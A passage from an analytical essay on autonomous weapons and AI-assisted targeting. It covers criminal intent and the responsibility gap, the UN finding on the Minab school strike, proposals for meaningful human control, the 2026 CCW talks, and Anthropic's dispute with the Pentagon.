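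Amodei suggests that oversight of these weapons may need to involve branches of government other than the executive. For example, a weapon could require approval from both the defence ministry and a court before anyone removes hospitals from its list of prohibited targets. This would be a stronger safeguard than relying on the commander, but only where courts are independent, and the governments most likely to order a massacre are the least likely to have such courts. The approval requirement would also have to withstand tampering by engineers with months of physical access to the weapon.

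Making AI loyal to the law instead of to a leader also has drawbacks, which Filan discusses with Davidson. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and the law of armed conflict leaves a lot to judgement. But even a simple rule against shooting unarmed people who are not resisting would have forbidden nearly all the killing at My Lai. Such rules are the most promising to build into machines, because they leave a commander little room to argue about proportionality.

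### Killing without anger

Arkin's argument depends on anger, fear and revenge being major causes of atrocity. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In what they call systematic killing, people assign their victims to a category, divide the work so that responsibility is spread thinly, and treat killing as a procedure. They argue that autonomous weapons work this way by design.

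Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's resistance to taking part in mass violence. The first is authorisation, in which people leave moral judgement to a legitimate authority. With an autonomous weapon, people may defer to the machine, which seems superior, instead of to an officer. The second is routinisation, which breaks the work into technical tasks, so that an engineer adjusts a threshold without thinking about whom the weapon will kill. The third is dehumanisation, which strips victims of their status as people. Renic and Schwarz think classification by sensor data does this automatically, because the weapon detects only a pattern that fits a category.

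Their historical cases range from British sweeps of the countryside in the Boer War to the Nazi camps, where guards classified prisoners with coloured triangles. They say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, and use the extreme cases to show a process that also operates in milder forms.

The Vietnam War is the paper's most useful example here, because it shows how a system can change what people intend. American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which pushed soldiers to count almost any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not set out to have farmers killed. But units that needed a higher body count had a reason to kill them, and those deaths then counted as progress.

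Renic and Schwarz see a similar drift in the US drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed, highest-level terrorists, but standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

These cases are good evidence that a lack of anger does not prevent atrocities, but weaker evidence that autonomous weapons will cause more of them. People did the killing in every case, often out of racial hatred or ideology, so it is hard to separate the effect of the system from the aims of those who built it. Armies also use systems to restrain violence. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the laws of war are standard rules, meant to hold whatever a soldier feels. They also note that many accounts of drone warfare stress how close crews felt to the people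 they watched, and that the dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers.

Defenders of autonomous weapons dispute that these systems displace human moral judgement. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such weapons decide nothing and only execute targeting rules that people wrote. The philosopher Deane Baker likewise holds that the weapons reflect the intent of whoever chooses to use them and can therefore comply with law and ethics. Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete, because developers train these systems rather than simply program them, and the results are unlikely to be consistent in the confusion of war.

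Heller and Baker have a good answer to the claim that machines corrupt decent commanders, which is that such commanders can write narrow rules and decline to use the weapon where those rules would fail. Their argument is much less reassuring when the commander is not decent. If the weapon only executes human rules, it will execute "any transport in the red zone" as faithfully as any other. The pilots over Kherson mocked their victims and called themselves hunters, but the Commission also found an organised policy behind the attacks. That policy would remain even if machines without emotions replaced the pilots and the mockery stopped.

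## Legal responsibility for deaths nobody intended

The pilots over Kherson watched their victims on video before attacking, which gave the UN Commission strong evidence that they had committed war crimes. A crime is much harder to prove when a weapon kills someone nobody meant to kill, because criminal law generally punishes people only if they acted with a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. An officer who shells a village to kill the people living there commits a war crime, but an officer who shells it because his map is wrong may have committed no crime, even if just as many people die.

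A person who has committed no war crime may still have broken the law of armed conflict, because only some violations are crimes. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that prisoners of war have a right to musical instruments, but no war crimes law seems to punish a captor who withholds the instruments.

### What a prosecutor must prove

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects such as schools. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, the attacker must have intended the civilians or the civilian object to be the target. The crime can be committed even if nobody dies, and civilian deaths alone are not enough to establish it.

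Article 30 defines intent for the whole Rome Statute. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing about a risk is generally not enough. A soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier therefore lacks the required intent, however careless he was.

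Earlier tribunals accepted a lesser mental state, recklessness. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and ruled that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully" (quoted in Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). A reckless person knows there is a serious risk and accepts it. The tribunal did not count negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen, as wilful. Antonio Cassese, the tribunal's first president, gave an example of recklessness in which someone shells a town, taking "a high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians without wanting them to die.

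Lawyers disagree about how widely the lower standard applies. The tribunal for Rwanda was inconsistent even about extermination, the crime against humanity of mass killing. Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource, cites two of the tribunal's judgments that would have accepted recklessness or gross negligence and a later one that rejected this approach. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) adds that the case for recklessness relies on international tribunals, although states do most of the prosecuting. The US military, for example, generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately".

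Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute. Rona, who helped draft the Elements of Crimes, says the Statute's drafters left it out on purpose because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor took part in. Under Article 28, military commanders are responsible if forces under their effective control commit a crime, they knew or should have known about it, and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated. "Should have known" is close to negligence, a much easier standard to meet than intent. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC points out that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, so an autonomous weapon's error may leave no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. Command responsibility would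 still apply to a commander who did nothing despite knowing that human operators were using such weapons to hunt ambulances.

### A weapon that errs one time in twenty

Suppose a commander launches an autonomous weapon to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. She has read the trial results, in which the weapon attacked the wrong object 5% of the time. It destroys a van and kills its civilian driver.

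| Basis for responsibility | What someone must prove | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians (Rome Statute) | She meant civilians to be the target | Almost certainly fails |
| Attacking civilians (recklessness standard) | She knew of a serious, unjustifiable risk to civilians and accepted it | Depends on where and how she used the weapon |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime that she knew or should have known about | Fails if no person under her command committed one |
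| State responsibility | Her forces broke a rule, such as the duty to take precautions | Succeeds if they skipped feasible checks |

The first charge fails because she wanted to destroy armoured vehicles and expected the weapon to find one 19 times out of 20. A 5% chance of error is far below virtual certainty.

Whether she was reckless is harder to decide. She knew about the risk because she had read the 5% figure. If she had limited the search to twenty minutes and confirmed that civilians had left the valley, a court would probably not call the risk unjustifiable. But if a busy road ran through the valley and the trials had taken place on an empty range, she had reason to expect an error rate far above 5%, and the case against her would be strong.

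Her alternatives matter too. If crews with ordinary weapons picked the wrong vehicle 10% of the time in similar conditions, she halved that risk by choosing the autonomous weapon. Courts would struggle to make this comparison. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

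If she launches the weapon 100 times, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. A prosecutor could argue that she knew a wrong attack would occur in the ordinary course of events, as Article 30 requires. Her lawyer could answer that she never made civilians the target, and that every army that fires enough shells knows some will land in the wrong place. The defence seems stronger under the Statute as written. Uncomfortably, it means she could be nearly certain that her campaign would hit something she had no right to attack and still not legally intend any of the deaths.

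### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that such difficulties make autonomous weapons unethical, because armies can fight justly only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose badly, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the machine chooses for itself. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

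Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* credits the term to Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for autonomous machines in general.

Sparrow had in mind machines that choose for reasons of their own, a much stronger kind of autonomy than matching a camera image to a target profile. The Molniya drones around Zaporizhzhia reportedly only match images, so it does not seem unfair to blame the people who sent one to a petrol station in a city.

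Marta Bo, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a gap in legal responsibility that exists regardless of how autonomous the machine is. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), she argues that courts should accept some forms of risk-taking as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. These include recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a related idea from continental European law in which a person foresees a possible outcome and accepts it. Either would cover someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians.

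But Bo thinks that most cases where people and machines work together would not meet even these lower standards, because automation changes what people perceive. An officer who believes that the software has checked for civilians does not consciously accept a risk to them. Automation bias can therefore be a defence, because the more completely a reviewer trusts the screen, the harder it is to show that he knew it might be wrong. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) raises a similar problem, using the example of an operator who fails to stop a weapon that is about to hit a bus full of civilians. If he foresaw the danger and let the attack continue, he was at least reckless, but if he never noticed it, he may have been only negligent.

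One reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that decision. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes an apparent consensus among diplomats in the UN talks that legal responsibility stays with humans. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could work safely without her. On this view, commanders who send out a weapon they do not understand have already done wrong, even if it happens to hit the right target.

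This answers Sparrow well but does not fully answer Bo. The captain loses her command, a professional penalty that does not require proof that she intended the collision. A war crimes conviction could mean decades in prison, so courts have good reason to demand more before convicting. Armies could close much of the gap if they were willing to use lesser penalties.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. If its armed forces break the law of armed conflict, it owes reparation, which can include compensation. Many of the relevant rules, including the duty to take precautions, can be broken without anyone intending harm. The van driver's family would have to show that the commander's forces broke a rule, but would not need to know what she was thinking. If the army had tested the weapon properly and taken every feasible precaution, the death might be nobody's legal fault,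 as is already true of some deaths from artillery. The family would also need a court or other body with jurisdiction over the state, and often there is none.

Filler goes further and argues that institutions, not AI itself, create any accountability gap through what they choose or neglect to do. The failure to update the Minab record fits his argument, because the Pentagon could have linked its official target database to the tool in which an analyst flagged the changes, or made a named person responsible for acting on every flag. Filler also warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control and let their subordinates take the blame.

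He explains who should be responsible better than he explains how to hold them accountable. The institution that left a duty unassigned usually also runs the investigation.

### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in the Minab school strike by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the investigators interviewed 73 people for the report, which also covered Iran's killing of protesters, and used satellite images, videos and expert advice. The mission is not a court and cannot bring charges, but prosecutors could use its findings.

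The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile. It found that the attackers acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and that their failure to update the record and verify the target went beyond negligence, but it did not find that they knew the building was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, says that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. The mission's findings support this claim only in the sense that the attackers meant to hit that building.

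The choice of crime matters because, to prove an intentional attack on a civilian object, a prosecutor would have to show that the attackers meant to hit something civilian. An attack is indiscriminate, by contrast, if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon that they cannot aim at one or whose effects they cannot limit. The mission reasoned that attackers who strike a building without properly checking what it is, while knowing that it may well be civilian, have not directed the attack at a military objective as the law requires, even if they hoped the building was one.

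According to Al-Monitor (2026), the mission did find that Israel had committed the crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025. It also judged a second US strike on the first day of the war, on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, to be indiscriminate because it considered the weapon too imprecise for the area "irrespective of the intended target". The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

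The US government rejected the report. The Pentagon would not comment on it and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that nobody hit the school on purpose. Lack of intent is a defence against the charge the mission used for Evin, but not against the one it used for Minab.

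Legal experts are divided on whether the charge fits. Rona wrote in March that lawyers normally reserve it for attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, while the planners at Minab seem to have believed in good faith that they were attacking a naval base. He thought the duty to take precautions had almost certainly been breached. He returned to the subject after the UN mission reported, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026). The article's summary says that the mission could have done more to make a convincing case.

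Bo is more willing to infer a guilty mind. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she says that failing to verify a target is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that the planners would struggle to deny having accepted the risk. In *USA/Iran*, Amnesty International sees gross negligence if the planners did not recognise the building as a school, but recklessness and a possible war crime if they knew that a school stood beside the base and attacked without taking feasible precautions.

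The public evidence strongly supports a failure to take precautions, but recklessness is less certain. The mission wrote that "the US" was aware of the risk, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. The best public evidence of that is CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. But someone can know that many records are old without suspecting that this one is wrong. A commander who gave each of 1,000 old records a 1% chance of being wrong would expect about ten bad strikes, yet might sincerely believe that any particular building was a valid target. Launching the 5% weapon 100 times raises much the same problem.

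A trial is unlikely soon. The ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Rona argues that a future US administration could prosecute under the War Crimes Act, which sets no time limit when the crime caused a death. The act incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule does not list schools, so he has to argue that they count as buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The Pentagon's final report could at least show who knew what, and Congress is considering requiring the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times.

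### How AI changes the problem

Armies rarely punish ordinary mistakes either. In 2015 American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military found that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said these violations were not war crimes because that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar writes that the people involved faced minimal discipline. She adds that the United States often pays victims' families without admitting wrongdoing, and that these payments are not intended to meet the international standard for reparation.

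Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar who argues that autonomous weapons only execute rules people wrote, uses this record to defend them. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he honestly but wrongly believes it is an enemy tank commits no crime. Heller argues that it is inconsistent to accept this and still object to autonomous weapons because nobody would go to prison for their mistakes. In his view, this gap in criminal responsibility should worry us only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

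Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Her reply quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, the journalist who investigated the air war against the Islamic State, on how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The targeting officer thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks the intelligence was good. Using AI also involves the people who labelled the training data, built the model and chose its settings. When Bo wrote, she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so courts had not said how they would divide the blame. She notes that in some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

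Heller's comparison leaves out a difference in how the mistakes happen. When a soldier mistakes a bus for a tank, investigators can ask what he saw and whether he honestly believed it was a tank. When an autonomous weapon misclassifies a bus as a tank, nobody has a belief about that bus to investigate, because nobody looked at it. A court has to examine the decision to launch, which may have been reasonable given what the commander knew. With decision-support software, a person has a belief about the target, but that belief may rest only on trust in the software.

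AI can also make responsibility easier to establish. An army seldom knows how often a particular soldier misidentifies vehicles, but it can test software and record the result, and a commander who has read that result cannot claim not to have known the risk. Filler adds that software can log the information it used and the options it rejected, though he stresses that keeping a record isn't enough to hold anyone accountable. Bo is less optimistic about tracing errors in models that even experts struggle to explain. But she notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to set them up properly could breach the duty to take precautions.

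Copies of a recognition model share its flaws, so an error by one copy is a warning that others may make the same error. If a commander knows that a weapon has attacked a bus and launches another with the same model over the same road the next day, she would have great difficulty presenting a second such attack as an accident. A commander's best defence would be that nobody had told her about the first attack, which is quite possible when the weapon has no video link and destroys itself in the process.

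## Rules that require human control

Courts can examine what a commander knew only after a weapon has killed someone. Rules on human control are meant to apply earlier, by limiting which weapons armies may use and how. Many proposed rules rest on the idea of meaningful human control, which became popular in the UN debate before anyone had worked out what it required.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that a person's presence is not enough for control, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They then propose two conditions for human control of a system, which includes the people and procedures around a weapon as well as the machine.

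Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief that it is raining counts as knowledge only if you would not believe it on a dry day. Likewise, a weapon tracks its user's reasons only if it would have behaved differently had those reasons called for something else. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

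The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, an officer can be responsible for what a weapon does after she loses contact with it, provided she understood the weapon when she launched it.

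Tracking restates the gap between intent and outcome, but it is more demanding than the four-part formula. The formula covers how often a strike turns out as someone meant, while tracking also covers whether it would have done so if the facts had been different. The officer who wants to destroy a fuel tank now, while nobody is near it, gets the outcome she intended if her drone blows up the tank while the site is empty. But she was partly lucky, because the drone would have attacked even if workers had been standing beside the tank.

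The Minab strike fails on tracking despite all the people who approved it, because the target record stayed the same after the building became a school. It is less clear whether the strike also fails on tracing. An analyst noticed the change, but the published accounts do not identify anyone whose job was to act on it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. The drones over Kherson, for example, tracked their pilots' reasons very well. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count, since a weapon might track a legislator's or designer's reasons instead of the operator's. No machine responds to every relevant fact, so someone has to decide how much responsiveness is enough.

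### What each limit would do

An officer cannot easily check whether a weapon "responds to reasons", so diplomats have tried to turn the idea into limits she can follow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group dated 18 December, listed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It also covered ways to deactivate the weapon. These limits keep a weapon in situations where its lack of understanding is less likely to get the wrong person killed.

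The ICRC would limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars, warships and missiles. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that such objects are much less likely than a bus that briefly carries soldiers to be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The limit mostly raises *s*, the chance that the weapon selects the right object, and it would have ruled out a drone that searches petrol stations for propane tanks, like the one in Zaporizhzhia. But armies badly want to hit supply lines, and the limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking bridges and civilian trucks full of ammunition. Piloted weapons could still attack them, but a pilot needs a link that the enemy can jam.

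Limits on area and duration reduce the chance that a sound judgement goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a valley at random, on average one every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 3% for a twenty-minute search and 91% for a 24-hour one. Doubling the area might roughly double the traffic. But a radar crew that transmits for a few minutes a day will probably survive a twenty-minute search, so the commander must launch more weapons or find the radar some other way.

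A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a bad order or a flaw that many drones share, though it does not make any single attack more accurate. If low sun makes 100 drones mistake farm trailers for rocket launchers, requiring a person to review the results after five attacks would reduce the worst case from 100 wrong attacks to five, as long as that person can see what the five hit. But the pause also gives a real enemy time to move or shoot back. A ship facing a hundred incoming missiles could not stop after the fifth, so a sensible rule would set a different cap for missile defence.

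An operator who can abort an attack can respond to facts that change after launch, but only if someone is watching and the link survives jamming. The draft allowed a weapon to comply by destroying or deactivating itself instead. A timer would stop a drone from searching for targets for hours after the battle has moved on, but it would not protect civilians who arrive a minute before impact.

Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. Otherwise, a commander might approve one target profile and the weapon might apply another. The adjustable drones that the Pentagon wants from its Swarm Forge project would break such a rule unless a person approved each change. Requiring approval would make the drones slower to adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage during an attack.

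The most ambitious proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would prohibit any weapon triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering may look much like one still fighting. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

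The ban would improve *s* where recognition is weakest, but it would put an army at a serious disadvantage when facing infantry at night with its radio links jammed. That army would have to rely on artillery, mines and its own soldiers, who also make mistakes. The ban also would not protect everyone, since people die inside or beside the objects that a weapon attacks.

### How national standards differ

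The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the phrase is deliberately flexible and does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The directive also requires realistic testing and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them.

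The Pentagon last issued the directive in January 2023, and a legal paper by Aurel Sari (2026) still cites that version. The more visible change in 2026 came in the targeting doctrine, which envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. That doctrine leaves the directive in place but gives some idea of how broadly "appropriate" might be interpreted.

Charles Trumbull's hypothetical weapon, which circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours searching for tanks, shows how the standards differ. The American directive could allow it if it passed testing and review and a commander thought the mission suitable. The ICRC would accept the tanks as targets but would want much tighter limits on area and time wherever civilians might appear. If the weapon were searching for soldiers on foot, the directive could still allow it, but the ICRC would ban it everywhere.

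Britain and France fall between these positions. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. France says it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it accepts partly autonomous ones that identify and engage targets within limits set by commanders. Both countries reject full autonomy but keep wide discretion over anything short of it. In Geneva, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the French delegate said France could live with the chair's draft and reminded colleagues that it was not a treaty. The British delegate stressed that the draft had to be legally and operationally sound.

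Russia also says that human control is important, but it wants each state to choose the form and methods of that control, according to its delegate in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. A government that wants to field a weapon would then also decide whether its own control over the weapon is good enough. The American standard, which uses the word "appropriate", has a milder version of the same problem. The word can be reasonable in a rule that covers both missile defence and a drone over a city, but it gives outsiders little basis for saying that a particular weapon fails the standard.

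### The September 2026 text

The expert group's September 2026 report sets out elements for an instrument on these weapons, the first detailed set that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed on. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, without intervention by its operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes this description and the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

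In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous under the description if people give it only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to attack. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that its planners have identified themselves. This implies that a weapon limited to such attacks falls outside the description.

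The diplomats' distinction is sensible because it is close to the difference between choosing a target and describing one, but it will be hard to apply. If a formation of eight trucks splits up and joins civilian traffic, the weapon has to identify which trucks belong to the group, and the person who identified the formation is no longer choosing the targets.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari sees another difficulty. Earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers those "operating together" with it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, in a different combination each time. Lawyers may therefore be unable to tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon they are supposed to review.

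According to Human Rights Watch, changes in the last days removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for intent, because a commander cannot sensibly limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict. The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature was already gone from the draft by July.

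Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the agreed text is not binding and that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. In a separate UN transcript, another delegation wanted to keep the concept of human control because investigators need it to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Governments with such different views could all accept the text partly because it lets them decide what control means in practice.

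### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to keep developing an instrument. The group is expected to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

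Most governments wanted more. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and during the conference campaigners counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms producers that voiced opposition.

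The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm if armies use them well. Both countries are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. However, existing law does not specify how many hours a drone may search or whether it may target people, so two armies that both want to obey the law could reach opposite answers. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" for this reason.

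Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. They would probably get a stronger text there, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said after the conference that a binding agreement was still possible.

### Why target lists fall outside the rules

Decision-support software mostly falls outside these talks because a person decides whether to act on its output. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier version of the UN description would not cover such systems, and the final version also requires that a system be able to engage a target without its operator intervening. The limits the ICRC wanted would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab even if states had adopted all of them, because people approved the target.

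The UN description makes the rules depend on a formality, namely whether a person approves each target. The rules cover a drone that chooses among tanks in an empty desert but not software that proposes hundreds of buildings in a city, even if the person approving each one has only a minute to look. Evidence on reviewers suggests that their contribution depends mainly on what they can check for themselves, which the UN description leaves out.

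There may be a partial exception, because under Sari's reading a network component could fall within the description merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. Target-ranking software that sometimes sends its results directly to an autonomous weapon might therefore need a legal review, but the same software would not need one if it sent them only to an officer's screen.

A defensible reason for the omission is that armies have always used tools to analyse intelligence, and a rule covering every such tool would include spreadsheets and maps. States could avoid this by regulating the procedure instead of the software, for example by requiring recent evidence for every target and making a named person responsible for each record. These requirements would satisfy tracking and tracing better than a limit on area or duration, which would not correct a database that lists a school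 as a naval base.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Without binding rules, some restrictions have come from suppliers. Anthropic, whose model Claude the US military uses, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

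Anthropic's main argument for the restriction, made by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. In court, the government added that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because a supplier might change or restrict a system that soldiers depended on.

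Courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

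Nobody elected Anthropic, and it would be strange for a company's contract to settle how a democracy fights. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy, so a promise to follow it gives much less assurance than a contract or a law would. Neither side really answers the other's point. Congress could resolve this by writing limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every defence secretary.

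The restriction would have covered only part of the problem anyway. Mother Jones notes that the Pentagon is using Claude in the war with Iran, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect Claude's role in preparing target lists there.

### Jamming and speed

Military critics object that conditions at the front no longer allow human control, because jamming cuts the link to a drone before it reaches its target and some attacks come too fast for anyone to approve a response.

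Much of this objection concerns weapons that the proposed rules would still allow. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine use AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. A pilot who has already chosen a vehicle gives up only the chance to abort during that time. Jamming is a good reason to allow terminal guidance, but a much weaker reason to let a drone search a city.

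Speed matters most in defence against missiles, which the ICRC counts among military objectives by nature. The ICRC's proposals would still allow a ship's defences to shoot at missiles automatically, but the designers would have to prevent attacks on airliners.

If infantry are advancing on a trench and every radio link is down, the defenders could die because a ban stops them from using autonomous weapons against people. Supporters of the ban have to accept this risk openly. They can answer that the same weapon could not recognise surrender if it were sent over a village the next day, and that a rule with an exception for emergencies would probably break down in the first war where it applied.

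### Rivals who do not comply

A government may also fear, with some reason, that its enemies will ignore any rule it accepts. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Limits on autonomy are also harder to verify than a ban on mines, because a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. Even the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia left doubts about what the software had done.

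But armies already follow rules that their enemies break. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians still applies when the other side bombs a hospital. Ukraine's reported rule against full autonomy in the last stage of an attack is a closer example. It shows that a country can restrain itself under extreme pressure, but officials were considering relaxing the rule, which shows that the pressure continues.

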